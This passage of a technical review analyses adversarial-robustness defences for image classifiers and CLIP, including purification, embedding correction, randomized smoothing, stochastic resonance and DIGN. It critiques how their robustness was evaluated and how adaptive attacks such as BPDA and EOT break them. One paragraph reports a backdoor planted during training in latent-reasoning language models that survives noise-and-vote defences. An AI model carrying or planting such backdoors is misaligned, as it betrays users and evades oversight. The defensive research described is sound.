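With $\sigma = 0.5$, the denoiser moves a value of 0.6 to 0.98, close to the clean value it probably came from. But if an attacker has pushed a clean $+1$ to $-0.1$, the denoiser moves it to $-0.38$, further into the wrong class, because its output is the best estimate based on the corrupted input alone.

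The denoiser can still make the attacker's job harder. If the next layer switches class at 0.8, an attacker would only have to lower the feature from 1 to 0.8 without the denoiser, but has to lower it to about 0.27 with it. An attacker whose perturbation can move the feature that far will still succeed.

The same function can also hide the gradient. Its slope at $v = 1$ is about 0.005. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the slope there is so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero, and PGD starting from the clean value doesn't move. The defence would look perfect in that test, but lowering the feature to 0.07 would still change the label, and BPDA would expose this weakness.

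Real denoisers have thousands of inputs, which makes defence harder. Training keeps the average error low over the perturbations in the training data, but an attacker needs only one perturbation that the denoiser handles badly. If the denoiser is differentiable, the attacker can search for that perturbation by running PGD on the denoiser and classifier as a single network. The denoiser's layers can also have adversarial examples, as the classifier's do.

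### CLIP's shared embeddings

Several recent defences correct an image's representation in CLIP. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector called an embedding. OpenAI trained the two encoders on 400 million captioned images, raising the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and its caption and lowering it for mismatched pairs. The embeddings of a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" therefore point in similar directions.

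This makes CLIP a classifier without further training. If $z$ is the image's embedding and $t_c$ is the embedding of a phrase that names class $c$, the predicted label is

$$\hat y = \arg\max_c\, \cos(z, t_c).$$

Undefended CLIP classifies 95.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 0% under AutoAttack. Adversarial training helps, but it tends to make CLIP much less accurate on clean images from datasets that the training didn't cover. Correcting $z$ when the model runs would avoid that loss. It would also take little compute, because $z$ is a single vector with far fewer entries than the image has pixels.

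### CLIPure

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIPure*, proposed moving $z$ towards embeddings that are typical of clean images before comparing it with the class names. They began with a theoretical argument for working in this space. They modelled an attack as a random process in which each small step follows the sign of the loss gradient and adds some Gaussian noise. Purification is the same process run backwards, with an extra term $\nabla \log p$ that points towards more probable images. They defined purification risk as the KL divergence between the two processes. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is never negative. Their result is a lower bound on this risk:

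$$R \;\ge\; \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma^2 \Delta t\, \|\nabla \log p(x_{adv})\|^2\big] - \mathrm{KL}(p_{adv}\,\|\,p_{clean}).$$

Here $\Delta t$ is a short time step. The first term is small when probability varies smoothly around adversarial examples. The second term lowers the bound when adversarial and clean examples have very different distributions. The best space for purification would therefore be one where probability varies smoothly and adversarial examples are clearly separated from clean ones.

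One study compared four ways of estimating an image's probability, using 512 ImageNet images attacked with AutoAttack. A pixel-space diffusion model barely separated clean images from adversarial ones. The latent space of an image-only autoencoder separated them better, and the two estimates based on CLIP embeddings did better still. Their KL divergence was several orders of magnitude larger than that for pixels.

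This argument has problems. A low lower bound doesn't mean a low risk. The minus sign also appears to be a mistake. The derivation takes the logarithm of a product, which should give the sum of two terms, but Zhang and colleagues subtract the second. With a plus sign, a bigger gap between adversarial and clean examples would raise the bound. Finally, Zhang and colleagues measured the gap using attacks on undefended CLIP, and an attacker who knows about the purification can look for perturbations whose embeddings seem probable.

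The purification itself is gradient ascent on the direction of $z$. CLIP ignores the length of an embedding when it compares images with text, so each step

1. splits $z$ into its length $\rho = \|z\|$ and its direction $u = z/\rho$;
2. estimates how probable the embedding is for a clean image;
3. updates the direction, $u \leftarrow u + \eta\,\nabla_u \log p(z)$;
4. restores the length, $z \leftarrow \rho u$.

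Zhang and colleagues used ten steps with $\eta = 30$. When they updated $z$ directly, without separating its length, they struggled to get robust accuracy above 10% on ImageNet.

The two variants differ in the second step. CLIPure-Diff uses the diffusion prior from DALL-E 2, an image generator. This network learned to remove noise from CLIP embeddings, and an embedding counts as probable if the network can predict the noise added to it. CLIPure-Cos needs no generative model. It takes the text "a photo of a.", with no class name, and treats an image embedding as more probable the closer it is to that text:

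$$\log p(z) \propto \cos(z, \bar t).$$

Cos took 1.14 times as long as plain CLIP. Diff took about 28 times as long, while DiffPure, which purifies pixels with a diffusion model, took more than 6,000 times as long.

In the first tests under AutoAttack, CLIPure-Cos kept 91.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 72.6% on ImageNet at 4/255, while CLIPure-Diff kept 88.0% and 65.0%. The best earlier ImageNet result in the comparison was 59.6%, from networks trained to resist attacks, whereas CLIPure involved no training.

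### The corrected results

The current version of the paper withdraws the claim that these were genuine adaptive attacks. To attack CLIPure properly, the gradient must pass back through all $N$ purification steps:

$$\nabla_x L = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_N}\,\frac{\partial z_N}{\partial z_{N-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial z_1}{\partial z_0}\,\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial x}.$$

Each purification step contains a gradient, so differentiating it requires second derivatives. The software calculates these only if the `create_graph` option is on, and Zhang and colleagues had left it off. AutoAttack therefore never had the true gradient of the defended classifier.

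The original results contained warning signs. The attack lowered the ImageNet accuracy of Cos only from 76.3% to 72.6%. On a dataset of car photographs, Diff did slightly better at 4/255 than at 2/255, which Zhang and colleagues first attributed to randomness in the diffusion prior. They had also run only the gradient-based PGD parts of AutoAttack. They now acknowledge that Square Attack, the gradient-free part, would probably have exposed the problem.

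They have since run it at 8/255, on 512 images from each dataset:

| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | No attack | First AutoAttack result | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, undefended | 95.2% | 0.0% | 4.1% |
| CLIPure-Cos | 95.6% | 91.1% | 3.3% or 3.7% |
| CLIPure-Diff | 95.2% | 88.0% | 74.6% |

The correction's text and table give figures for Cos that differ by two images. Over 13 datasets, Cos averaged 3.56%, against 3.61% for CLIP with no defence. Diff averaged 59.89%, but a BPDA attack reduced it to 0.1%, so neither variant is robust to a white-box attacker. The correction gives no new figure to replace the 72.6% on ImageNet. An older table in the same paper still lists 93.5% for Cos and 94.6% for Diff under BPDA with EOT, which is inconsistent with the new result.

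Even the black-box result for Diff needs some caution. Diff draws random noise whenever it purifies an embedding, which hampers query-based attacks like this one. The correction also describes Diff as over 15 times as robust as TeCoA and FARE, two adversarially trained versions of CLIP. In that comparison, however, both average 73.5% clean accuracy, almost exactly the same as ordinary CLIP, whereas they averaged 54.2% and 61.1% in the paper's earlier tests on the same 13 datasets. The new test may have mistakenly used the ordinary CLIP weights for both models.

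Cos fails because its updates overshoot. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gradient of cosine similarity is always perpendicular to the vector being updated, so with a step size of 30, each update turns the embedding by nearly 90°. For example, if an embedding starts 75° from the blank text, the first step turns it by 88°, leaving it 13° past the text. The second step turns it back by 82°, to 69° on the original side. After ten steps it is still 58° from the text.

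All of this happens in the plane that contains the embedding and the blank text, so the result is a mixture, $\alpha z + \beta \bar t$, with both weights positive. Up to a common factor, the score for class $c$ becomes

$$\alpha\, z^\top t_c + \beta\, \bar t^\top t_c.$$

The blank text is about equally similar to every class name, so the second term adds nearly the same amount to every score and hardly changes the ranking of the classes. Each image therefore keeps the label it would get without that term. This is why clean accuracy was so high, but it also means that attacked images are still misclassified.

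### Reversing the attack

Other defences for CLIP try to work out which way the attack moved the embedding, then move it back. They assume that an adversarial perturbation is more fragile than the content of the picture, so rotating an attacked photograph slightly or adding noise to it should undo part of the attack while leaving the subject recognisable.

Let $c$ be the clean embedding and suppose the attack moves it to $f = c + a$. If the transformations remove a fraction $q$ of the displacement, the average embedding of the transformed images is $\bar f = c + (1-q)a$. The defence moves from $f$ towards $\bar f$ and usually beyond it:

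$$\hat f = f + \lambda(\bar f - f) = c + (1 - \lambda q)\,a.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is plain averaging, which leaves part of the attack in place. Recovery is exact when $\lambda q = 1$, so if the transformations remove 40% of the displacement ($q = 0.4$), exact recovery requires $\lambda = 2.5$.

Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, used a horizontal flip and four small rotations. They found that the embeddings of an attacked image all shift in nearly the same direction under these transformations, while those of a clean image scatter. ATAC corrects the embedding only if the shifts agree closely enough, with an average cosine similarity above 0.85 to their mean. Its equivalent of $\lambda$ is 7. (As printed, its formula subtracts the embeddings in the opposite order, which would push the image further from the transformed versions. This is probably a slip.)

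Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, independently built a similar defence called directional bias-guided defence. It applies 31 transformations, including crops, JPEG compression, noise and blurs, and keeps the 16 versions for which CLIP's predictions are most certain. If the shifts agree, it uses $\lambda = 2.5$; otherwise it uses the plain average. The assumption held well when the attacker didn't know about the defence, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between the estimated direction and the true direction back to the clean embedding. Across three attack settings and 15 datasets, robust accuracy was 34.8% with plain averaging and 92.1% with $\lambda = 2.5$.

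Both defences seemed to make attacked images easier to classify than clean ones. With ATAC, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.8% under PGD and 79.4% without an attack. Based on the equation, this may be because the correction moves the embedding past $c$ when $\lambda q$ is greater than 1. The attacker used the true label to find the direction that lowers its score most, so the attack contains information about that label, and overshooting in the opposite direction raises the label's score.

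Liu and colleagues' defence correctly labelled 95.8% of the attacked Caltech101 photographs that CLIP had misclassified before the attack. When the attacks used CLIP's predictions instead of the true labels, the defence's average accuracy over six datasets was 66.8%, just below the 67.5% on clean images. When Su and Balogh raised the limit on pixel changes to 127.5/255, half the brightness range, the average accuracy of their defence, ATAC, rose from 81.4% to 88.7% on six datasets. It fell to 35.4% under targeted attacks, which don't use the true label.

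A fixed $\lambda$ and a fixed set of transformations also suit some attacks better than others. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, tried to estimate how strong a correction each image needs. They add weak and then stronger Gaussian noise to the image and measure how far its embedding moves each time, $d_{low}$ and $d_{high}$. The relative increase,

$$s = \frac{d_{high} - d_{low}}{d_{low}},$$

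tends to be larger for stronger attacks, because weak noise leaves an attacked embedding deceptively stable. The defence then averages the embeddings of ten noisy copies made with noise of standard deviation $0.03 + 0.042s$, and extrapolates with $\lambda = 2$. It makes the correction only if $s$, plus a measure of how much a mild alteration changes CLIP's predictions, reaches a threshold of 0.7.

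On 12 datasets, ReACT-CLIP kept between 58.5% and 61.0% accuracy under ten-step PGD at every tested bound from 1/255 to 16/255. Defend-CLIP, an earlier defence with a fixed noise level and a gate that used only $s$, fell to 10.6% at the largest bound. Malik and colleagues attacked only images that CLIP had classified correctly, so the leaked labels couldn't inflate their results. However, they attacked CLIP without the defence, so the steady accuracy shows that the correction adjusts well to larger ordinary attacks but is little evidence of how it would handle attacks designed to take it into account.

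#### Attackers who expect the correction

An attacker who knows about the correction can exploit the overshoot. If $\lambda q = 3$, for example, the corrected embedding is $c - 2a$. The attacker can then move the image slightly *away* from a wrong class, and the defence will reverse that movement and double it.

Liu and colleagues ran an adaptive test of this kind on Caltech101, using 100 PGD steps at 4/255, with BPDA for the parts that block gradients and EOT for the random transformations. Accuracy with the defence was 1.29%, compared with 99.4% against an attacker who didn't know about it. Plain CLIP still classified 81% of the same adaptive images correctly, so most of the errors came from the defence's correction. Even at 1/255, with ten steps and a different CLIP model, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 50.8%.

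They point out that the shifts still agreed closely for about 81% of these images, so a defender could detect the attack. But this attack was not designed to avoid detection, and Tramèr and colleagues had already shown that an attack can fool a classifier and its detector at the same time.

Su and Balogh tried two adaptive attacks on ATAC, replacing the correction's on–off threshold with a steep S-shaped curve to make it differentiable. The first attack makes the shifts agree so that the correction switches on, and maximises the error after the correction. The second tries to keep the correction off. Their results for six datasets average 7.7% accuracy under the first attack and 24.6% under the second. Avoiding the correction is harder because an untargeted attack naturally produces shifts that agree. Both attacks ran for only ten steps, so longer ones might well reduce these figures. Su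 and Balogh count the extra computation an attacker needs as an advantage of ATAC, but it takes only about 0.65 seconds per image.

| Defence and test, all at 4/255 | Clean | Attacker unaware of the defence | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC, six datasets | 57.3% | 79.7% | 7.7% |
| Directional bias-guided defence, Caltech101 | 94.8% | 99.4% | 1.3% |
| ReACT-CLIP, 12 datasets | 65.4% | 61.0% | not in the main tests |

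ReACT-CLIP's correction has the same form as the other two. An attacker could try to manipulate both its direction and its estimate of how much correction is needed. A proper test would average gradients over the random noise, replace the threshold with a smooth curve, and include the change in noise level when computing the gradient.

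## Added noise and averaging

ReACT-CLIP averages noisy copies of an image to estimate which way an attack pushed the image's embedding. Other defences add random noise or shift the image by a few pixels, then use the average of the results directly.

It isn't obvious why this should help, because every copy contains the attacker's perturbation. With independent noise $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_N$,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (x + \delta + \xi_i) = x + \delta + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \xi_i,$$

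and as $N$ grows the last term vanishes, leaving the attacked image. A linear network gains nothing either, since its average output over the copies is just its output for the average copy. Averaging can only help through the network's nonlinearity. If the network reacts strongly to $\delta$ at the image itself but less strongly at nearby points, averaging over those points weakens the reaction.

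### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. It comes with a guarantee that no attack within a certain radius can change the winning label. Zeng, Su and Huang (2021), in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, write the smoothed classifier as

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\, P\big(f(x+\xi) = c\big), \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

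Let $p_A$ be the probability of the winning label and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Then the winner stays the same for every perturbation with an $L_2$ length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published this result in 2019. For example, suppose $\sigma = 0.5$, 90% of noisy copies get label A and the other 10% get label B. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$, the certified radius is $0.25 \times 2.56 = 0.64$.

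A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\|\delta\|$, and the formula comes from the worst case for the defender. For a given starting share $p_A$ of votes for label A, the worst case is a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, with A on one side and label B on the other. A's share then falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$. A shift of 0.64 is 1.28 standard deviations, so A's share falls from 90% to 50%. The argument makes no assumptions about the network, so a cleverer attack can't get around it.

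The radius is fairly small, though. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74. A radius of 0.64 covers a uniform change of only about 3/255 for a CIFAR-10 image, and less than 1/255 for an image of ImageNet size.

The guarantee also takes a lot of computation, because nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly and the defender has to estimate it, usually from more than 100,000 noisy copies per image. More noise increases the radius for a given vote but makes the images harder to classify. In Zeng and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network was 93.2% accurate without noise, 80.8% with $\sigma = 0.25$, 68.2% with $\sigma = 0.5$ and 49.4% with $\sigma = 1$. The average certified radius was largest at $\sigma = 0.5$.

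### Smoothing in latent space

Most of the computation comes from running the whole network 100,000 times. Zeng and colleagues split the network into an encoder $f_e$ and a classifier $f_c$ and added the noise to the encoder's output. The encoder then runs once per image, and only the classifier runs for every noisy copy.

The formula now gives a radius $R_z$ in latent space, which says nothing about pixels if the encoder can amplify small changes. Suppose, however, that the encoder never stretches the distance between two images by more than a factor $L$, known as its Lipschitz constant. If $\|x' - x\| < R_z/L$, then

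$$\|f_e(x') - f_e(x)\| \le L\,\|x' - x\| < R_z,$$

so the label can't change. The certified radius for pixels is therefore $R_z/L$.

For an ordinary network, $L$ is hard to compute, and multiplying the bounds for each layer soon gives a bound too loose to be useful. If each of nine layers might double a distance, the bound is $L = 512$, and a latent radius of 0.64 shrinks to 0.00125 in pixel space.

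Zeng and colleagues avoided this by building the encoder from layers that preserve length, so that $L = 1$ and the latent radius carries over to the pixels unchanged. One way to make such a layer starts from any matrix with $A^\top = -A$ and computes

$$Q = (I - A)(I + A)^{-1}.$$

The resulting matrix $Q$ is always orthogonal, however training adjusts $A$, so it rotates or reflects its input without changing the input's length. For a convolution, the same calculation works separately at each frequency. The activation function, GroupSort, sorts the values within small groups instead of setting negative ones to zero, and sorting doesn't change a vector's length. Residual connections become weighted averages of a block's input and output, which can't stretch distances either.

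The results below are for $\sigma = 0.5$:

| | Accuracy | Average certified radius | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise on pixels | 68.24% | 0.564 | 12.7 s |
| CIFAR-10, half the network orthogonal | 66.68% | 0.533 | 7.8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 13/18 of the network orthogonal | 62.14% | 0.485 | 5.8 s |
| ImageNet, noise on pixels | 71.92% | 1.166 | 87.7 s |
| ImageNet, about half the network orthogonal | 68.45% | 1.063 | 48.1 s |

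Adding the noise halfway through the network cut certification time by 39% on CIFAR-10 and 45% on ImageNet. This saves time because fewer layers have to run, not because the latent space is smaller. In the CIFAR-10 network, the latent space had 32,768 dimensions, over ten times as many as the image.

The orthogonal layers reduce accuracy even without noise. Making half of the CIFAR-10 network orthogonal lowered its accuracy from 93.15% to 86.92%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the orthogonality constraint limits what the encoder can express and makes it harder to train.

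They report the average radius rather than certified accuracy, the share of images that a defence both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. The results therefore don't show how many images are safe from, say, a perturbation of length 0.5. The ImageNet radii also look surprisingly large. With pixel noise at $\sigma = 0.25$, the average radius was 0.654 and accuracy was 73.9%. If misclassified images are counted as having zero radius, a typical correctly classified image must have kept its label on about 99.98% of noisy copies.

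### Noise in hidden layers

Adding noise to the hidden layers of an ordinary network gives no useful certificate, because nothing limits how much the earlier layers amplify a perturbation. Training can also make the features larger, which weakens the effect of fixed-size noise, just as it does with a fixed threshold.

Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, describe several earlier defences of this kind. Random self-ensemble trains with noise in the convolutional layers and averages several noisy predictions. Parametric noise injection learns the noise level along with the network's weights, and Learn2Perturb alternates between training the noise and training the network. Stochastic activation pruning, which needs no retraining, drops hidden activations at random and scales up those that remain.

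An EOT attack with 500 steps and ten random draws per gradient succeeded against stochastic activation pruning on every image. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), repeated the attack with a single draw per gradient, and it still succeeded on every image. They also used a single draw per gradient against four other defences that EOT had already broken. With no more gradient computations in total than the original attacks, they succeeded on at least 96% of images in each case. The attacks worked because they took many small steps, which averaged out the randomness.

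More randomness makes the attack harder, but it also makes clean images harder to classify, so defenders train the network to cope with it. Gao and colleagues argue that this training takes away the protection. Their simplest example has one input, $x$, which is normally distributed with variance 1 around $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. The classifier looks at the sign of $x$, and the attacker can move $x$ by up to $\epsilon$. The defence adds noise with mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$. For $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, their formulas give these results:

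| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, classifier retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where noise seems to help until training and voting remove the benefit. The middle column shows that noise never improves accuracy under attack. With enough votes, the defended classifier becomes the original one again, as expected, because the classifier in this example is linear. In a deep network, the vote can produce a different classifier from the original, so randomized smoothing may work there.

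Jumpei Ukita and Kenichi Ohki's defence also adds randomness to features. Lao and colleagues tested it against an attack that works through feature noise too. On CIFAR-10, the defence raised accuracy from 1.7% to 8.1%. When they limited the size of the attacker's changes, it raised accuracy from 2.1% to 11.1%.

Noise and voting have also failed against a backdoor in language models. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, Parekh (2026) planted the backdoor during the training of models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words. Adding Gaussian noise to those vectors and taking a majority vote left the backdoor's success rate at 100%. This threat differs from a gradient-based attack because the attacker controlled the training instead of changing only the input.

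### Stochastic resonance

Stochastic resonance recovers detail that a coarse measurement loses. Rounding 0.3 to the nearest whole number always gives 0. If random noise between −0.5 and 0.5 is added first, the result is 1 about 30% of the time, so the average over many tries is 0.3.

Lao and colleagues adapted this idea to adversarial attacks, using small shifts of the image in place of random noise. Their defence needs no training. It

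1. shifts the image by every whole number of pixels up to $d$ in each direction, which gives $N = (2d+1)^2$ copies, or 49 for $d = 3$;
2. runs each copy through the network up to a chosen layer;
3. enlarges each feature map to the size of the image and shifts it back, so that the same content lines up;
4. averages the aligned maps, shrinks the result to the original size and passes it to the remaining layers.

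Averaging the shifted images themselves would blur them. The defence moves the features back to their original positions before averaging, so it should lose less detail.

Let $v_i$ be the change that the attack causes in the aligned features of copy $i$. The average change has an expected squared length of

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|\frac{1}{N}\sum_i v_i\Big\|^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\Big(\sum_i \mathbb{E}\|v_i\|^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} \mathbb{E}\langle v_i, v_j\rangle\Big).$$

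Suppose every $v_i$ has typical length $s$ and the changes are uncorrelated across shifts. The second sum is then zero and the first is $Ns^2$, so the typical length of the average is $s/\sqrt{N}$. With 49 shifts, the effect of the attack would fall to a seventh of its original size.

The assumption of uncorrelated changes is the weak point. Every copy contains the same perturbation, and an adaptive attacker looks for one that pushes all the copies in the same direction. If each pair of changes has correlation $\rho$, the typical length is

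$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{N} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{N}\Big)\rho}.$$

Lao and colleagues measured these correlations in a small vision transformer under an adaptive attack. The average was 0.09 at the first layer and between 0.21 and 0.41 in the later ones. They took this as support for the assumption because the changes were far from perfectly aligned, but the changes were also far from uncorrelated. With 49 shifts, a correlation of 0.09 would reduce the attack's effect to 33% of its original size, and a correlation of 0.41 would reduce it only to 65%. Adding more shifts would hardly help, since the effect can't fall below $s\sqrt{\rho}$.

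The main CIFAR-10 tests used an adversarially trained 18-layer network, with $\epsilon$ = 8/255:

| Attack | Without averaging | With averaging, attacker unaware | With averaging, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.02% | 84.93% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 46.37% | 55.17% | 52.39% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 47.38% | 55.53% | 52.73% |
| Strongest of four attacks on each image | 45.90% | 53.68% | 50.95% |
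| AutoAttack | 44.11% | 49.78% | not reported |

The defence keeps about six of the nine points it gained under PGD when the attack is adaptive, which is better than most filters do. Because the shifts are fixed, the attacker can compute exact gradients without averaging over randomness. The lack of an adaptive AutoAttack figure matters because the gain under AutoAttack was already smaller, at 5.7 points. If an adaptive version reduced that gain by three points, as it did with the other attacks, about half of it would remain.

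These results are probably weak evidence about denoising features. Lao and colleagues averaged the features after the last convolutional block. After that block, this type of network only averages over positions and applies a linear layer, so averaging the features is almost the same as averaging the class scores of the shifted images. Shifting the feature maps back makes little difference, except at the edges.

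On ImageNet, they tested averaging at different depths of an undefended 50-layer network. At 8/255, accuracy under PGD rose from 8.5% to 16.9% when they averaged after the first convolution, 24.9% after the second residual block and 21.8% after the third. They suggest that deeper features no longer shift with the image, so shifting them back works less well. But a strong attack should reduce an undefended network's accuracy to almost zero at this bound, so the attack was probably weak, and a different layer might work best against a stronger one.

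Lao and colleagues also count the time and memory that an adaptive attack needs as an advantage of the defence. The attack took eight times as long on CIFAR-10, and it needed 10.6 GB of memory for one ImageNet-sized photograph, which nearly fills the graphics card on which they timed the defence. But an attacker can avoid the memory problem by computing the average features first, then working backwards through one shifted copy at a time and adding up the gradients.

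One comparison of stochastic resonance with randomized smoothing used stereo matching, which estimates depth from two camera images. At a bound of $\epsilon$ = 0.005, an iterative attack caused an average error of 64.0 pixels. Stochastic resonance cut this to 18.0, the 71.9% reduction that the abstract highlights, but randomized smoothing cut it to 11.1. At twice the bound, stochastic resonance had the lower error, 44.8 pixels against 62.6 for randomized smoothing.

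### Noise before a bilateral filter

In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) add Gaussian noise to an image and then apply a bilateral filter many times, both in training and in use. The method filters pixels, but its rationale could also apply to features.

The argument for combining a filter with random noise concerns the shape of the set of adversarial inputs around a clean image. Suppose this set has a fixed volume. The best shape for the attacker then depends on the defence. An ideal filter pulls every altered image part of the way back to the clean one. If it halves the distance, the attacker needs a misclassified image less than half the perturbation bound from the clean one. A thin filament of adversarial inputs extending towards the clean image would provide one while using very little volume, but random noise would almost always knock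 the attacked image out of it. Against noise, the attacker would prefer a thick ball, which leaves less volume to extend close to the clean image. Combining the filter and the noise should therefore stop some attacks that would get past either one alone.

This argument is better as a motivation than as an explanation. The noise had a variance of 0.032 per pixel value, which gives it a length of about 9.9 on a CIFAR-10 image, while the largest perturbation allowed at 8/255 has a length of 1.74. Noise this strong moves the image far outside the region that the argument describes, and the result depends on how much of the noise the filter removes and how well the network classifies the image despite the rest.

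In tests on a small network without adversarial training, the noise and the filter reinforced each other. Accuracy under an EOT attack on CIFAR-10 was 0.2% with neither, 1.2% with the filter, 12.0% with noise and 18.9% with both. Adding the noise after the filter instead gave 15.1%. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, noise alone gave 36.1%, nearly as high as the 37.1% with both. The attacks averaged each gradient over only two random draws.

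Stalder and colleagues then combined the method with adversarial training on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | 87.44% | 58.28% | – |
| WRN-28-4 with noise and filters | 86.32% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WRN-28-10, long training | 90.12% | 64.40% | – |
| WRN-28-10, long training, with noise and filters | 90.52% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WRN-82-12, earlier published result | 93.04% | 71.41% | – |
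| WRN-82-12 with noise and filters | 90.12% | 74.32% | 73.00% |

The noise and filters seem to add 9.0 points for the smallest network under standard AutoAttack, but only 4.1 when the attack averages over the noise. The larger networks lose less of their gain under the averaging attack. Stalder and colleagues still found a benefit against an attack that leaves out the noise and targets the filtered image. They suspect the filter masks gradients to some extent, especially at larger bounds.

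They place their best model second on RobustBench under AutoAttack and third overall, based on their own comparison with the leaderboard's figures. The ranking is not official, and the leaderboard accepts only defences without randomness, according to RobustBench's page on PyPI, an index of Python software. Under EOT, the model scores 73.00%, slightly below the 73.71% of the best network without noise or filters. Its main advantage is that it needed only about 35% as much computation to train.

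A later test was less favourable. Ye and colleagues trained their own WRN-28-4 with the same combination and got 59.40% under AutoAttack with 20 draws per gradient. That is only about a point above the 58.28% that Stalder and colleagues measured without noise or filters, although differences in training and test images make the comparison rough.

These results suggest adding noise to features just before a filter that can remove most of it, such as the non-local averaging in Xie and colleagues' denoising blocks. In those blocks, however, the residual connection would carry the noise around the filter. The earlier layers could also learn larger features to make the noise relatively small, so the noise would probably have to scale with the features or be added after an encoder with a fixed Lipschitz constant.

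### DIGN

DIGN, the defence that Ye and colleagues propose, combines noise and filtering of pixels with changes to the hidden layers. It starts from an adversarially trained network and freezes all its weights. Before each activation function, it inserts a tiny network $r_c$ for each channel $c$, called an adapter, so that a value $u$ becomes

$$\psi_c(u) = \max\big(0,\; u + r_c(u)\big).$$

The adapters add about 6% to the number of parameters. They train on adversarial images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to the pixels, and the attack used in training averages over four draws of the noise. After training, DIGN adds 50 passes of a bilateral filter between the noise and the network. It makes one random prediction per image, without voting over several.

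The reported results are remarkable. Under AutoAttack with 20 draws per gradient, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 46.99% to 76.11%, with no loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 23.20% to 46.16%. Without any extra training images, a small network did better on CIFAR-10 than any AutoAttack score in the comparisons above, including those from very large networks trained on many millions of synthetic images. Tests on parts of the defence give some idea of where the gain comes from:

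| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-4 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Original adversarially trained network | 46.99% |
| With noise only | 39.04% |
| With adapters only | 45.45% |
| Noise and adapters, whole network trained together | 45.95% |
| Noise and adapters, original network frozen | 69.99% |
| The same network with the noise switched off | 37.38% |
| Noise, adapters and filter (DIGN) | 76.11% |

With the noise switched off, the adapted network is still 81.9% accurate on clean images but is easier to attack than the original. The adapters therefore do not make the features themselves more robust. The protection depends on the attacker not knowing what noise will be drawn next.

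Ye and colleagues explain it by comparing gradients for different noise draws on the same image, without the filter. The average cosine similarity between these gradients was 0.43 when they added noise to the original network and 0.001 with the adapters, so with the adapters the directions were practically unrelated. The attacker has to choose one perturbation before the defence draws its noise. To first order, a shared perturbation can raise the average loss by at most $\epsilon\,\|\mathbb{E}[g]\|_1$, where $g$ is the gradient for one draw. This bound is small if the gradients mostly cancel.

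This could be real robustness, but it would also make the average gradient very hard to estimate. Suppose the gradients for different draws have similar lengths and an average cosine similarity of $c$. An average over $K$ draws then has a cosine similarity with the true average gradient of roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (1-c)/(cK)}}.$$

With $K = 20$, this is 0.97 for the network with noise only, but 0.14 for the network with adapters, which would need about 1,000 draws per step to reach 0.7. An attack also averages over its steps, as Gao and colleagues found, so it can make progress with poorer estimates. Still, Ye and colleagues report results for at most 30 draws. Without the filter, accuracy under 20-step PGD was still falling at that point, from 74.90% with 5 draws to 70.33% with 20 and 68.67% with 30.

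With the filter, accuracy fell only from 80.49% to 79.67% over the same range. Ye and colleagues see this as a sign that the filter makes the defence more stable. The 50 passes of a bilateral filter might instead make the gradient less useful, in which case more draws wouldn't help the attacker much. An $L_2$ attack of length 0.5 also barely lowered accuracy, from 82.31% on clean images to 82.22%.

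Two further attacks gave accuracies close to the main result. One turned off the noise and skipped the filter's derivative, as in the simplest form of BPDA, and left accuracy at 75.81%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left it at 75.69% after 5,000 queries. These results are evidence against the simplest kind of gradient masking, but neither attack is especially strong here. The first ran for only 20 steps, computed gradients as though 50 rounds of filtering changed nothing, and ignored the noise the defence depends on. The noise also hampers Square Attack, even with 20 predictions averaged for each score.

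K-winners-take-all also looked robust until Tramèr and colleagues estimated the gradient at each attack step by averaging across 20,000 noisy copies of the input. A comparable test of DIGN would use at least a thousand noise samples per gradient, a model trained to approximate the filter, and several hundred attack steps.
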